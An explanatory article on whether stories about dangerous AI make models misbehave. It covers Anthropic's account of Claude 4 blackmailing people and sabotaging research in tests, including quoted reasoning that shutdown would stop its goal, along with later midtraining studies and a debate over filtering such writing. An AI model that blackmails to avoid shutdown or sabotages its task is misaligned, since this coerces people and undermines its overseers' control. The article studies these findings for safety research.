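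The company explained the behaviour in May 2026. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is the short account, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in a longer post with the same title. They had considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude well behaved was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour.
2. Bad habits were spilling over from other training, such as training to make Claude more capable.
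3. The safety training had a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it, which The Next Web (2026) described as an AI "role-playing the part of an evil AI". They write that the model had "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of an AI in such a story.

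One piece of evidence is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often when the name was Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model fell back on other characters when given another name.

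Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Misbehaviour fell, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories, along with documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

To test the rival explanations, the researchers gave several versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning. Their behaviour improved, which would be unexpected if the rewards were encouraging blackmail. But the training used only tasks aimed at preventing harm, so the result counts against that explanation more than against the other.

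Other kinds of training changed the behaviour even more. In a set of tests where Claude misbehaved 22 percent of the time, the researchers tried these:

| Training material | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | About 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

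The explained refusals also reduced the rate to about 1 percent when the researchers used nearly three times as many of them, but the advice did so with a small fraction of that text. The success of the advice doesn't quite fit the science fiction account, because the examples contain no story about an AI in danger, yet they changed what the model did when it was in danger itself. They may have improved the model's picture of how an AI behaves, or they may simply have taught it to reason better about ethics.

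A remedy can work without showing what caused the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Anthropic did not report that removing science fiction from Claude's training data stopped the blackmail. A model could also have learned blackmail from the many stories in which people do it, or arrived at it by reasoning about how to achieve its goal. In the reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote, one model's grounds for blackmail are that being shut down would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal and that the affair is its most effective leverage. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made this objection, arguing that AI behaves badly in both fiction and reality because doing so serves its goals.

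According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this test. The company had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### When other researchers tried it

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the theory on a stronger model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on their bad documents and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

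The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copies that had learned from good and bad documents mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had learned from neither. The copy that had learned from bad documents did better on one test, and the one that had learned from good documents did better on a test of blackmail. When the copies had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent, whatever the AI in the story does. If so, training a model on warnings about deceptive AI might improve its behaviour.

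This is a partial replication at best. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the benefits of good documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the two companies used different documents, and Anthropic's later training aimed to prevent harm, while OpenAI's focused on solving problems. The benefits of good early text may fade unless later training reinforces them.

Two smaller studies also suggest that the documents a model trains on can shape its values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of such compassion, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*,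 found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had trained on first.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for when such effects fail. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models learned from documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, and others from documents about clerks who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was right.

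When the researchers later made the two motives conflict, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had learned from the charter documents. They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. This time the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

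Baines and colleagues used one main setting and usually trained each model only once, and their documents weren't about evil AI. Still, their result suggests that background text determines a model's behaviour mainly when later training doesn't, and that a few clear examples in later training can outweigh a large amount of background text. That makes old robot stories less of a worry if companies supply good examples. But if a company accidentally includes a few bad examples, good stories probably won't prevent the damage.

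### Whether people should write less about the danger

If stories about dangerous AI make AI dangerous, people who warn about it seem to have a duty to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has heard this objection often enough to publish a reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that any one text is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else a model learns from, and that later training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks made a model cheat more, but fairly simple later training removed most of the effect.

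The point about a single text is hard to dispute, since 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples had so little effect in Tice and colleagues' study. The point about later training is weaker, because it holds only for situations that training covers. If Anthropic is right about the blackmail, Claude 4 misbehaved in the kind of situation its later training had left out.

The strongest reason to keep writing about dangerous AI is that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. On the matched questions, Tice and colleagues found that removing most text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points. Adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered them by 36, even with the text about dangerous AI left in. Doing both had about the same effect as adding the stories alone. Writers won't all agree to stop writing about rogue AI, and if they did, they would give up the warnings for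 the smaller of the two benefits.

The good stories also depended on the warnings. Tice and colleagues built their scenarios from writing about AI risk, and in many of the good ones the AI considers doing something harmful, then decides against it. An author can't write a convincing story about an AI that chooses not to deceive its makers without having thought about how it might. Warnings may also lead companies and governments to take precautions.

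AI Futures Project adds that if the problem turns out to be serious, companies should clean their training data. Companies choose what their models learn from, so they can do this without anyone having to stop writing about dangerous AI. Transformer describes two ways to do it. Companies could filter out stories of villainous AI, though they would have to catch roughly 90 percent of them for this to work. Or they could label the stories as bad and train models not to imitate them, which might also keep models from imitating similar unlabelled stories. A third option is to publish many more stories about AI that behaves well, and one organisation has received a $5,000 grant to explore a publishing house for them.

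Researchers who publish transcripts of real models misbehaving have more reason to be careful than novelists do, as the Claude 4 case shows. An expert consulted by AI Futures Project thought that text about a particular model was riskier than text about AI in general, because a later model might identify with the one described. Detailed accounts of how companies monitor their models could also help a misbehaving model get around the safeguards. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told Transformer that leaving these accounts out of the training data would force the model to work out how to do this for itself, which gives people a better chance of catching its mistakes. That would be a good reason to filter out such accounts even if robot stories turn out to be harmless.
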